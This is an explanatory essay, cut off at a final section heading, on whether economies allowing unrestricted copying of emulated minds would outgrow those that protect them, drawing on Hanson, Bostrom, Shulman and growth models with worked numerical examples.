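# Would economies that allow unrestricted copying of emulated minds outgrow those that protect them?

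## What is an emulation economy, and why would protecting its workers mean limiting copies?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. In the procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) outlines in *The Future of Human Evolution*, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices. Software would then assemble the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and a computer would run models of all these parts together. The resulting software copy, called an *emulation*, could do the work that person could do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation by whether a model reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. A program trained on someone's diary might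 imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

In an emulation economy, emulated minds do most of the work. A *lax economy* puts no limits on copying emulations, deleting them or making them work, while a *protecting economy* limits copying or guarantees emulations a standard of living above subsistence. Several writers argue that the lax economy would outgrow the protecting one and end up buying or overpowering it. That argument depends on what the protections are, and most of the plausible ones would restrict copying, whether or not the people proposing them intend that.

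The economics of emulation is a theory about a technology that may be a long way off. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and by the definition above nobody has emulated a fly's. The largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and their collaborators published it in September 2026. It contains about 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems had shown a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form memories, as a worker would need to. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the many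 public demonstrations that followed the September map and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, want to infer those quantities from richer images, but report that the paired recordings of structure and activity needed to learn how do not yet exist. Mapping is also expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost for larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost more than eight trillion dollars.

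### How copying pushes wages down to subsistence

Average income can rise only when the economy grows faster than the population, and Bostrom attributes today's high incomes to a long period of such growth. Population growth is limited because people choose to have fewer children than they could support, and because a child takes 15 years or more to grow up. Copying eliminates the wait for children to grow up, since a copy of a trained adult is already trained. It also weakens the effect of people choosing small families, because the few who want many copies have to wait only for hardware.

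In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and start life in debt. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, and she stops agreeing only when the wage reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Other lawyers may find copying repellent, but their refusal does not keep the wage up, because a few willing lawyers can fill the entire market. A large fraction of all contract lawyers will then be copies of one person.

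Suppose that 10,000 human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that renting the hardware for one emulation, including energy and upkeep, costs $8,000 a year. Suppose also that four times as many lawyers find work when the wage halves. The first copy earns $92,000 a year more than it costs to run, so investors keep financing copies until the wage falls to $8,000.

| Situation | Yearly pay per lawyer | Lawyers at work | Total pay |
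|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $100,000 | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| Free copying, hardware at $8,000 | $8,000 | about 1.56 million | $12.5 billion |
| Free copying, hardware at $4,000 | $4,000 | 6.25 million | $25 billion |
| Legal pay floor of $20,000, hardware at $8,000 | $20,000 | 250,000 | $5 billion |

Pay per lawyer falls by 92 per cent while total pay rises more than twelvefold, which fits Hanson's prediction that wages will fall as total wealth grows. Pay settles at the *subsistence wage*, which just covers what an emulation needs to run and is too low for a human lawyer to live on. Technical progress does not help the emulations much in this example, because cheaper hardware produces more lawyers at lower pay. The last row shows that a law setting only a minimum wage also limits copying, which stops at 250,000 lawyers, about a sixth of the number under free copying.

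Carl Shulman and Bostrom later made the same argument for digital minds of every kind, including emulations, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that producers would keep making minds and hardware until wages equal the cost of one more mind, which could push pay towards machine subsistence as natural resources become scarce. They add that an owner who deletes an emulation can immediately load a newer one onto the same hardware, so there would be constant economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds.

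Hanson concedes that several things would slow the fall in wages, though they would not stop it. Some jobs need a body, most have to be learned alongside co-workers, and a million copies of one person may be short of fresh ideas. A more serious objection is that a family of copies could restrict its own numbers, as a cartel restricts output. In the example above, a family with the whole legal market to itself would do best by stopping at about 390,000 lawyers earning $16,000 each, twice the cost of hardware. Wages therefore fall to subsistence only if there are rival families who cannot conspire, a condition that Hanson states only in a footnote. This seems a reasonable assumption for most trades, though perhaps not for all. Hanson also doubts that emulations would become as poor as possible, since competition would not eliminate spending on rest or comfort that pays for itself in better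 work.

### Whether poor and numerous lives are a bad outcome

Hanson does not regard this future as a disaster. In his view, an emulation that keeps making copies as wages fall shows that it prefers many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a more leisured life without them. Poverty might also be milder for emulations than for humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind need not suffer from disease, pollution or ageing, and that virtual goods tend to be cheaper than the housing and transport humans need.

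Hanson expects falling wages to select for capable people who value life even when it is hard. He expects investors to speed this up by seeking out candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay their loans. After enough rounds of copying, the emulations who approve of their lives are the ones investors picked for approving. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard even for minds as capable as a human adult, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom's 2004 paper includes a scenario in which the fittest way to live is non-stop drudgery, and friendship, humour and play disappear because they earn nothing. Hanson would presumably reply that evolved minds might value such lives anyway.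 Whether that reply is enough depends on how much weight to give people's approval of their lives when they were selected for approving.

### How fast the numbers could grow

The literature contains three well-known figures for the speed of this growth, and they measure different things. In the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the whole economy would double in about a month, possibly less. One argument for this figure extrapolates from history. By Hanson's estimates, the economy of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and that of farmers about every thousand, while industrial economies double about every fifteen. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold and then 65-fold, and another jump within that range would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months, though two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third. The other argument is physical.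 Once factories can make workers, the economy can grow about as fast as factories and their workers can build more of both. The 1994 article already describes the emulated population growing as fast as factories can make brains and bodies, if somebody will pay for them. Shulman, writing about emulations in 2010, spoke of doubling in weeks, which is in the same range.

Bostrom's figure is for population, not economic output. A population of emulations could have "a potential doubling time of days or less" because copying software is nearly instantaneous and a copy needs no childhood. But copies need computers to run on, so population can double every few days only while there is idle hardware, or while emulations accept slower running speeds or a smaller share of each machine. Otherwise, population can grow only as fast as factories make more computers. The gap between the two growth rates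 matters more for wages than either rate does separately. Population can double in days, while the economy needs at least weeks, and income per head falls while population outgrows output.

None of these rates could last. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Bostrom observes that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unrestrained copying increases the population exponentially, so the population must eventually outgrow its resources.

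### Why an income guarantee fails without control of copying

Bostrom argues that a state programme that topped up low wages to a guaranteed minimum income "would very quickly go bankrupt even given stellar economic growth rates" if the state also permitted unlimited reproduction.

Suppose a protecting economy has an output of $1 trillion a year and one million emulations, each with a guaranteed income of $20,000. The guarantee costs $20 billion, or 2 per cent of output. If output doubles every four weeks and the number of emulations doubles every week, the guarantee will take 16 per cent of output after four weeks and 128 per cent after eight.

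Hardware factories probably could not keep up with a population that doubles weekly, but that would only delay the scheme's bankruptcy. An emulation that receives $20,000 and costs $8,000 to run is worth copying even if the copy never works, so people will keep making copies as long as they can find machines. Because the guarantee pays each emulation two and a half times its running cost, the payments absorb all of the economy's output once running costs reach 40 per cent of it. An economy in which emulations do most of the work could easily reach that share.

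Shulman and Bostrom apply the problem to a universal basic income for both humans and digital minds. An equal payment to everyone would have to shrink until no human could live on it. Dividing the money so that each recipient benefited equally would send most of it to whoever is cheapest to keep alive, buying a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. In principle, every welfare state faces a version of this problem, since nothing stops people from having very large families; Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that has averaged nine children per woman. Human reproduction is slow enough for governments to ignore it, but Bostrom and Shulman write that a safety net that included digital minds would require rules on reproduction in the short run.

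### What protections could look like

A hard cap on the number of copies is the most direct measure, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that emulations keep the higher wages. If the law permitted only 250,000 emulated lawyers, the market wage in the earlier example would be $20,000, which is $12,000 more than the cost of hardware. Whoever held the permits could demand that $12,000 as the price of letting a copy exist, and there would then be fewer emulations, still living at subsistence.

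The second measure would bar anyone from creating an emulation without funding a decent life for it. Unlike a guarantee that the treasury pays, this could not bankrupt the state, because the person who decides to make the copy bears the cost and stops when it is too high. The required capital is hard to set, however, because it depends on the rate of return. At 5 per cent a year, a permanent income of $20,000 a year takes $400,000 of capital. In an economy that doubles every month, capital might return about 100 per cent a month, and then about $1,700 would be enough. When growth slowed to ordinary rates, that $1,700 would yield about $85 a year. If a regulator had set the requirement by boom-time returns, the guarantee would fail just when new money was hardest to find.

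Limits on working hours raise the cost of each copy if the law also requires the emulation to keep running in its free time; otherwise an employer can simply pause it. If every hour of work entitles an emulation to two hours of leisure, the wage for each working hour has to cover three hours of hardware, so employers will stop making copies at a higher wage than they would without the rule. Limits on deletion have a similar effect, because every copy, even one made for an afternoon's work, would need computers indefinitely. A government could soften the rule by letting owners store a paused emulation, which costs far less than running it, though it is debatable whether an emulation benefits from storage if nobody ever restarts it.

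The remaining protection, consent, affects copying least directly. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid using a mind capable of informed consent for work it has not agreed to do. This rule would ban slavery, including the piracy that worries Hanson, in which a thief steals one copy and makes millions of captives from it. It would not stop copying from pushing wages down, because that happens through copies who agree to work. These protections differ a good deal in how much they would reduce growth.

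### Proposals for regulating reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom defend controls on copying with a thought experiment in which people can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict the practice, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. If such restrictions would be acceptable for humans, comparable ones may be acceptable for digital minds, who really could reproduce that quickly. This seems a fair test, and it is a reply to the charge that limits on copying merely discriminate against machines. It does not show that any particular limit is fair, and an emulation who remembers a human life with full reproductive freedom may well feel the loss of that freedom.

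They suggest two forms of regulation. Before creating offspring, prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of reproductive permits. Because a cap alone is weak, the bond looks like the better protection for emulations, and a government could combine the two. Voting needs a separate rule, since otherwise whoever can afford the most copies wins the election. A person who makes copies could be required to share one vote with them.

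Bostrom and Shulman, who offer their later propositions "very tentatively", also suggest that regulation should prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, because firms and states that create minds for profit may lack the sympathies that restrain most parents. Enforcing this would require inspecting privately owned computers, where an owner could imprison or copy a mind without anyone noticing. They propose a digital inspector with full access to the machine, which would report whether it had found a crime and then delete its memories of everything else.

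Taxes are a milder measure than bans. Bostrom would prefer taxes and subsidies in most cases, so that society keeps the most productive uses of harsh forms of work while supporting minds with fuller lives. He would ban only the most dangerous types. Hanson, who opposes bans on copying, thinks that politicians under pressure would do better to tax emulations and copies and compensate the humans whose wages fall. Such a tax would protect humans rather than emulations, and Hanson acknowledges that, if each copy is counted separately, it would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

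All of these schemes need a government with power over the hardware. A government that protects emulated workers can inspect computers in its own territory, but not those in a neighboring economy with lax rules. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such controls in place for long, because any country that adopted them alone would fall behind the rest.

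## Who argues that lax jurisdictions would win, and how does the argument run?

The argument that a country would fall behind if it alone protected its emulations comes mostly from three people. Hanson argued in 1994 that a national ban on emulation would only postpone it. In 2004 Bostrom extended the point from bans to any policy that puts good lives ahead of output. Shulman added in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition between countries could be over quickly and could end in military domination. Bostrom thanks Hanson for comments and Shulman cites them both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent derivations would be. None of the three texts models two economies growing side by side.

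### Why a national ban would only delay emulation

Hanson was thinking mainly about outright bans. Voters already object to competition from foreign workers, and he expected them to object much more to "machine-people" with strange values, so governments might forbid emulation or copying. But without a world government or strong agreements among countries, some country would develop emulations sooner or later. Even a world government might fail to detect copying hidden by strong encryption. He also thought delay would make the eventual transition more dangerous. Hardware would keep improving during a ban, so the first emulations would be fast and cheap to copy. That would make the transition more sudden and increase the risk of military and social instability.

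This claim is about whether emulations will appear. Hanson did not predict that countries with emulations would overpower the rest. He saw "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the change and the general risks of upheaval. Emulated soldiers would be cheap and easy to replace, but he thought this left open whether attacking costs more than defending. He did expect people who refuse copying to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage" with a declining share of wealth and population.

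About two decades later, he made a bolder prediction in a Reddit Q&A, which Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reprints. He expected most places to go slowly, with commissions, reports and small trials. A few would let emulations (he calls them "ems") go wild, perhaps through neglect, and could quickly come to dominate the world economy. He acknowledged that this might cause conflict but thought that "eventually places allowing ems will win".

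In both statements the losers are countries that hold emulations back. Such a country probably could not keep up with a rival that copies its workers. But an economy that protects emulations still uses them and only limits their number or guarantees their standard of living. Hanson expected an economy that taxed copying to grow more slowly than an untaxed one, but faster than one with no emulations. Anyone who applies his prediction to protections therefore needs a further reason to think that protecting economies would lose too.

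### Selection between countries

Bostrom's paper concerns what he calls *eudaemonic* agents, who remain conscious and care about things like friendship, music and play for their own sake. He argues that if they compete freely with agents who only work and reproduce, the latter will take over. A government can prevent this inside its own borders with taxes and subsidies, but it also has rivals. Unless its policy happens to maximise total output, which Bostrom thinks a subsidy for eudaemonic activities cannot do, powers that aim only at output will outperform it. Selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", acting on whole sets of laws instead of individuals. The protecting power would then become marginal, die out or give up its policy.

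Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could keep such policies going. A singleton has no external competitors, so selection could not penalise it for producing less than it might. He uses the term broadly, to include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that provides for its own enforcement. He also warns that creating a singleton would reduce some risks but raise others, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

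The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One participant proposed treating all the copies of a person as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and one basic income, so that anyone who made too many copies would impoverish only their own unit. Another replied that the less efficient units would have to defend their resources against units that put more into work and competition, and that might attack by military or political means, or through hacking or propaganda. When the proposer assumed that a monopoly of power would enforce the law between units, the critic answered that this was again a singleton.

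Bostrom's inference depends on his explicit assumption that eudaemonic living reduces output. He thinks there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition will favour joyless work by default. The winner he describes also *maximises* output, which an economy without rules about copying may not do. Its owners might spend their profits on palaces, and it would then grow more slowly than its laws permit.

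### Fast growth and slow legislatures

Bostrom remarked that the long run might be quite short for emulations, and this speed is central to Shulman's argument. Shulman expected competition to favour *superorganisms*, families of copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the family, partly because employers could use such workers more productively. A country could forbid this way of working, but it might become much less competitive. With economies doubling in weeks, "a major productivity or growth advantage" could quickly give one nation economic and military dominance over countries that lacked such workers, or that had emulations but protected them from being used this way. Those countries might then abandon their regulations, or the leader might spread its values, by force if necessary. With a large enough lead, it could disarm everyone else.

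In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explains why growth might be so fast. Today a society can build machines much faster than it can raise skilled workers, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less to output. Copying emulated workers would remove this constraint. A cap on copies would partly restore it, which is the simplest reason to expect protection to slow growth.

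He also expects most emulations to crowd into a few enormous cities, because virtual meetings avoid the traffic that now limits city size. Only a few huge nations might then matter. Today, when a city's population doubles, productivity per person rises by about 10 per cent. If that relationship held, a city a thousand times larger would be about 2.6 times as productive per person, so an early lead in size would partly reinforce itself.

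The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objects that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. The argument could survive slower growth, but it would lose most of its urgency, because governments would have much longer to negotiate or copy one another's inventions. If two economies started at the same size, and the lax one doubled every four weeks and the protecting one every five, the lax economy would be about six times larger after a year. If they doubled every 15 years and every 18.75 years instead, which is the same proportional gap, the lax economy would need 195 years to get that far ahead.

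Speed also affects who gets ahead at the start. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the next jump in the world's growth rate to take about five years. He thinks the place where the new technology originates will have an advantage, though a smaller one than technologists assume. Having the necessary inputs and strong demand for the outputs matters more, which favours economies that are already prosperous and well balanced. Legal flexibility may matter most of all, because the transition would be over before a country that needs many years of consultation could begin even a small reform.

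Flexible law need not be lax, however. Hanson means places where new ventures can simply go ahead, or where a few decision makers can change the rules quickly and commit to keeping the changes. A government that had drafted its rules on copying in advance, and could pass them in a week, might fit the second description and still protect its emulations. The post gives a reason to expect slow governments to lose ground, but no reason to expect that protective ones will.

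The newest version of the argument concerns AI instead of emulations. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. Its main route is *superexponential growth*, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Under the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant, an economy twice as large doubles in half the time. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of output and another with 40, and the larger takes ten years to double. By then the smaller has grown by half, so the larger produces two thirds of the total. By year 19 it produces nearly 92 per cent.

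Both countries in this example have the same policies throughout, so under superexponential growth a gap can widen even when two economies protect emulated minds equally. A protecting economy that started sufficiently larger could pull ahead of a lax one. Forethought considers its conclusions tentative and thinks rivals may keep up by copying the leader's technology.

### The argument in four premises

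Put together, the argument needs four premises.

1. **Protection lowers growth.** With the same technology and resources, the protecting economy takes longer to double than the lax one (d_P > d_L). A rule that made output 10 per cent smaller but left the doubling time alone would not be enough.
2. **The gap persists.** It lasts until the lax economy is many times larger, whatever head start the protecting economy had.
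3. **Size converts into control.** The larger economy becomes able to decide what happens to the smaller one's resources or laws.
4. **No outside force stops it.** No singleton, treaty or coalition prevents the lax economy from arising or makes it adopt protections.

Hanson's 1994 article mostly concerns the absence of an outside force. Bostrom assumes that protection lowers growth, and Shulman does the most to connect size with control. The fourth premise, that the gap would persist, got the least attention until Forethought took it up, although the rest of the argument depends on it.

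### Three ways to lose

A protecting economy could lose by shrinking as a share of the world economy, being bought up, or being conquered. Its share would shrink as long as the lax economy kept growing faster, whether or not greater size gave the lax economy any control over it. Investors from the lax economy could gradually buy its land, energy supplies and companies if they saved enough and the owners were willing to sell. Conquest would require the lax economy to turn its output into weapons and then win, or at least make a credible threat.

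Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can be outcompeted. It may gradually lose its resources to competitors until it dies out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while its share of the world's population and wealth steadily declines. Purchase and force could both lead to extinction, but a shrinking share alone leaves everybody in the protecting economy alive and possibly rich. In the example with four- and five-week doubling times, the protecting economy's share falls from 50 to 14 per cent in a year, while its output grows about 1,350-fold.

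Bostrom calls even this peaceful outcome a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better purposes. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned. Most of the universe has no owner yet, and he expects the more efficient competitors to reach most of it first. A 14 per cent share of total output may be ample while output is growing. But once an economy reaches its *resource ceiling*, the point at which energy, matter or land runs out, it can no longer make up for a small share by growing.

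Bostrom also doubts that property rights would hold in the long run. Powerful competitors might seize resources in a coup or a series of small assaults, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Still, open war might not eliminate the eudaemonic agents. He expects shifting alliances rather than two camps, and if minds could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an ally, some eudaemonic agents might be safe inside the winning coalition.

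How bad a loss of share would be depends on who gains it. Bostrom has in mind competitors who are no longer conscious or who do only drudgery. The emulations in a lax economy would at first be copies of ordinary people, and many of them might think their lives worth living. Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents could do good on balance if they increased total resources, and the same would presumably hold for these emulations. On this view, the peaceful outcome is a disaster only if life in the lax economy becomes much worse than life in the protecting one. Selection for cheap and compliant workers might well make it so, but that claim is separate from the claim that lax economies would grow faster.

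### Deregulating before the race is lost

Protections could disappear long before a lax economy became large. Bostrom points out that powers expecting to lose may scale back their eudaemonic activities in advance, so changes that competition would take a long time to produce could happen at once. Shulman likewise thinks countries might abandon their regulations to avoid being dominated.

In the example above, a protecting government that deregulates on the first day stays level with its rival. If it waits 13 weeks, the rival's economy is 57 per cent larger, and if it waits a year, six times larger. If both economies then double every four weeks, the one that deregulated late never catches up. So a government that expects to give up its protections at some point has a reason to give them up immediately.

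If enough governments believed that lax economies win, they might all deregulate even if one of the argument's premises was false, and no protecting economy would be left as a counterexample. Two governments that both wanted to keep their protections might each drop them for fear that the other was about to. But a government that expects a small, lax neighbour to dominate it within a few years also has a strong reason to intervene while the neighbour is still small.

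### Which premise each objection attacks

Some critics will deny that protection lowers growth, arguing that well-treated emulations do better work or that factories and energy limit growth more than the number of workers does.

Other objections concern whether the gap would last. The slower economy might keep up through *technological diffusion*, the spread of techniques from the economy that discovers them to others. An early resource ceiling would end the race before the gap became large, and a big head start for the protecting economy might do the same. A protecting economy might also save more of its income than its rival. Caplan's doubt about monthly doubling also bears on how long the gap would have to last.

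There are two objections to the premise that a larger economy can use its size to gain control of others. Laws against foreign ownership would make it harder to buy control, and a *defensive advantage*, which exists when holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, would make conquest harder.

The argument assumes that no treaty, coalition or singleton stops the lax economy. Shulman describes how states that distrust each other might enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Each would contribute copies of its own trusted emulations to joint inspection teams, and regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would prevent them from carrying military secrets home. Hanson points to informal coordination in his blog post *The World Forager Elite*. He observes that most of the world adopted the same policies early in the coronavirus pandemic, and that authorities everywhere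 rejected alternatives such as challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, without allowing even small experiments. If rules on copying converged in the same way, there might be no place left that allows unrestricted copying.

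## Does protecting emulations slow growth, and by how much?

The claim that protection lowers growth depends on how quickly an economy can turn its output into more workers. Most economists who have modelled this were thinking of AI, but their arithmetic applies to any worker that a factory can produce, including emulations. In the simplest model, the slowdown depends only on how much the protecting economy spends on its emulations. In other models, the results range from no lasting slowdown to a gap between the economies that keeps widening, and a badly designed protection can slow growth far more than a generous one.

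### A model in which capital can build workers

If every worker runs on hardware, doubling an economy's capital, computers included, doubles both its workers and their equipment, so output doubles too. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output that a unit of capital yields in a month. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each month, then capital and output both grow at the rate g = sA − δ. Korinek and Suh (2024) reach this equation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* for an economy whose machines can do every task. Human workers still produce something in their model, but their contribution becomes negligible as capital grows.

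If we ignore wear for now and assume that the lax economy reinvests everything, it grows at the rate A. A protecting economy with the same technology spends a share c of its output, the *welfare share*, on its emulations beyond subsistence. It reinvests the rest and grows at (1 − c)A, so its doubling time is 1/(1 − c) times as long as the lax economy's. If the lax economy doubles in a month, the protecting economy doubles in 1.11 months with a welfare share of 10 per cent, and in two months with a share of 50 per cent. These figures only illustrate the rule, since nobody knows what A would be in an economy of emulations.

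Monthly doubling is a demanding assumption. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) fits a similar model to the US economy, with digital workers and other capital as separate inputs and a weight of 70 per cent on workers. If a digital worker costs $15,000 and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, output grows by about 30 per cent a year and doubles in a little over two years. Under the same formula, an economy would need workers costing about $1,300 each to double in a month, even if it reinvested all its output. A 10 per cent welfare share still lengthens the doubling time by a ninth, whether the lax economy doubles in a month or in two years.

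The simple rule understates how much protection slows growth, because both economies have to pay for energy, upkeep and replacement hardware before they can expand. If these running costs take 40 per cent of output, the lax economy can reinvest 60 per cent and the protecting economy can reinvest 60 per cent minus c, so the same welfare share reduces growth by a larger proportion.

| Emulations' pay, if running costs are 40% of output | Welfare share | Doubling time, ignoring running costs | Doubling time, with running costs |
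|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times subsistence | 10% | 1.11 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.5 times subsistence | 20% | 1.25 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 times subsistence | 40% | 1.67 months | 3 months |
| 2.25 times subsistence | 50% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 times subsistence | 60% | 2.5 months | No growth |

In both columns, the lax economy doubles in one month. The last row matches the earlier example of a $20,000 income and $8,000 running costs. In this model, paying emulations a quarter above subsistence slows growth only a little, while paying them twice subsistence triples the doubling time.

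*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the mechanism with two kinds of capital. An extra unit of AI capital raises growth by adding output. It also lowers growth to the extent that people consume more as a result, and because a larger stock needs more investment to keep growing at the same rate. A guaranteed standard of living increases this extra consumption because each new worker is entitled to some of the output.

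The slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests for two reasons. First, the owners of a lax economy will probably consume some of its output too. If welfare spending replaces luxuries that owners in the protecting economy would have bought, it does not slow growth. A government could also postpone the spending until the boom is over. Second, construction takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the delay before investment becomes working capital can reduce growth to about 60 per cent of what the simple model predicts. Delay slows a fast-growing economy proportionally more. If it reduces the lax economy's growth by that much and the protecting economy faces the same lag, a welfare share of 50 per cent lengthens the doubling time by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.

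### Slower growth, or only a smaller economy

So far, a permanent welfare share has meant permanently slower growth. That result depends on constant returns, the assumption that doubling capital doubles output at any scale. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. In his main example, doubling every input with technology unchanged raises output by only about 70 per cent. Even so, once machines (including emulations) can replace human workers, the world economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. Much of this growth comes from falling computer prices, which he assumes will keep halving every two years.

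The fraction of output that people reinvest does not appear in Hanson's equation for steady growth. Spending part of output on welfare would therefore have a *level effect*, a lasting proportional change in output, rather than a *growth effect*, a change in how fast output grows. Hanson does not consider welfare spending, but a rough calculation from his numbers suggests that if protection cut all investment by a tenth, the protecting economy would settle at about 70 per cent of the size it would otherwise have had, and then grow as fast as its rival. If protection halved investment, the figure would be about 10 per cent. The argument for lax economies requires a gap that keeps widening, but here the proportional gap would stop widening, though a country a tenth the size of its rival may well be in danger.

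Erdil and Besiroglu argue that increasing returns are more plausible, because a bigger workforce also produces more ideas. By their test, growth will accelerate if the returns to research and the returns to all the inputs an economy can build add up to more than one. They put the returns to research at 0.32, based on US data. The returns to buildable inputs are 0.77 in Hanson's example, so his economy would pass the test if it could turn workers into researchers. Growth can also become unstable in Hanson's own variant, in which technology improves with experience. When the weight of labour that only humans can do falls from 25 per cent to 24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without limit.

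More recent models disagree about whether automation leads to runaway growth, in which output becomes unbounded in finite time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that automation and capital accumulation together can produce it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo finds that growth can continue indefinitely without running away, because the growth of computing power, which he takes as given, determines its rate.

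When growth accelerates, an economy that spends even a small share of its output on welfare can fall far behind. If two economies start at the same size, each has a growth rate proportional to its size, and one spends 10 per cent of its output on welfare, that economy will have grown about 7-fold when the lax one has grown 20-fold, and only 9-fold when the lax one has grown 100-fold. It could have kept pace by starting a ninth larger. For a boom that lasts a year or two and consists mostly of building more of the same factories, constant returns seem a fair middle assumption. Over longer periods, returns could be increasing or diminishing.

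### Paying for each copy, or capping the number

If every copy must have funds for a decent life, the number of emulations can still grow as fast as the economy. This endowment can stay invested in factories and computers, so the economy loses only what the emulation spends beyond subsistence, which is the welfare share c. The rule might also discourage some worthwhile copying, but it would not change the mechanism of growth.

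A hard cap on copying brings back today's shortage of workers to run new machines, because the workforce can no longer grow along with capital. With Erdil and Besiroglu's weights for capital and labor, a fixed workforce needs ten times as much capital to double its output, and another tenfold increase to double it again.

The formula in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which concerns physical work that computers cannot yet take over, shows where this leads:

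g_Y = (1 − β)g_Q + βg_L + βg_A

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_Q that of computing power, g_L that of the number of workers, and g_A that of how much each worker can do. The weight β measures how much production depends on workers. Computers are bought out of output, so computing power cannot outgrow output indefinitely unless computers keep getting cheaper. Setting g_Q equal to g_Y gives g_Y = g_L + g_A. Long-run output growth is therefore limited to the workforce growth the law allows plus any improvement in the workers themselves.

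If a government let the number of emulations rise by 2 per cent a year, and techniques did not improve, output would double every 35 years, about 400 times as long as the month a lax rival would take. A bigger workforce would also produce more ideas, which would speed growth somewhat. Erdil and Besiroglu, modelling human population growth, estimate that output grows about 1.5 times as fast as the workforce. Their parameter values seem to imply about 2.4 times, since capital grows at that rate in their equations and output has to keep pace with it in a steady state. Even at 2.4 times, the economy would take more than 14 years to double.

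A cap on the number of emulations slows growth much less if it rises quickly. If the government let the number double every six weeks, output could also double about every six weeks. A legislature could limit copying without falling far behind other economies by tying the cap to the size of its economy, but the emulation population would then not stay small.

Closing only a few occupations to copies can also slow growth substantially. In a variation on his main example, Hanson supposes that people will always want some services from real humans, and that this work keeps a weight of 5 per cent in production. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This lengthens the doubling time by half, compared with about 5 per cent for a welfare share of 5 per cent under the simple rule, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Korinek and Suh consider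 a similar policy of reserving jobs such as priest and judge for humans to keep wages up. They also find that slowing automation can greatly benefit workers, but that it means "forgoing a growing fraction of output".

In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson also objects to strong limits on reproduction. Their supporters hope to prevent strong selection pressures, and he thinks this commits them to letting culture drift, however bad the results. If he is right, a capped population might gradually adopt worse habits and institutions, with nothing to remove them. This would also slow growth, though nobody has estimated by how much, and competition between firms might remove many of them without any births or deaths.

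### Taxing copies

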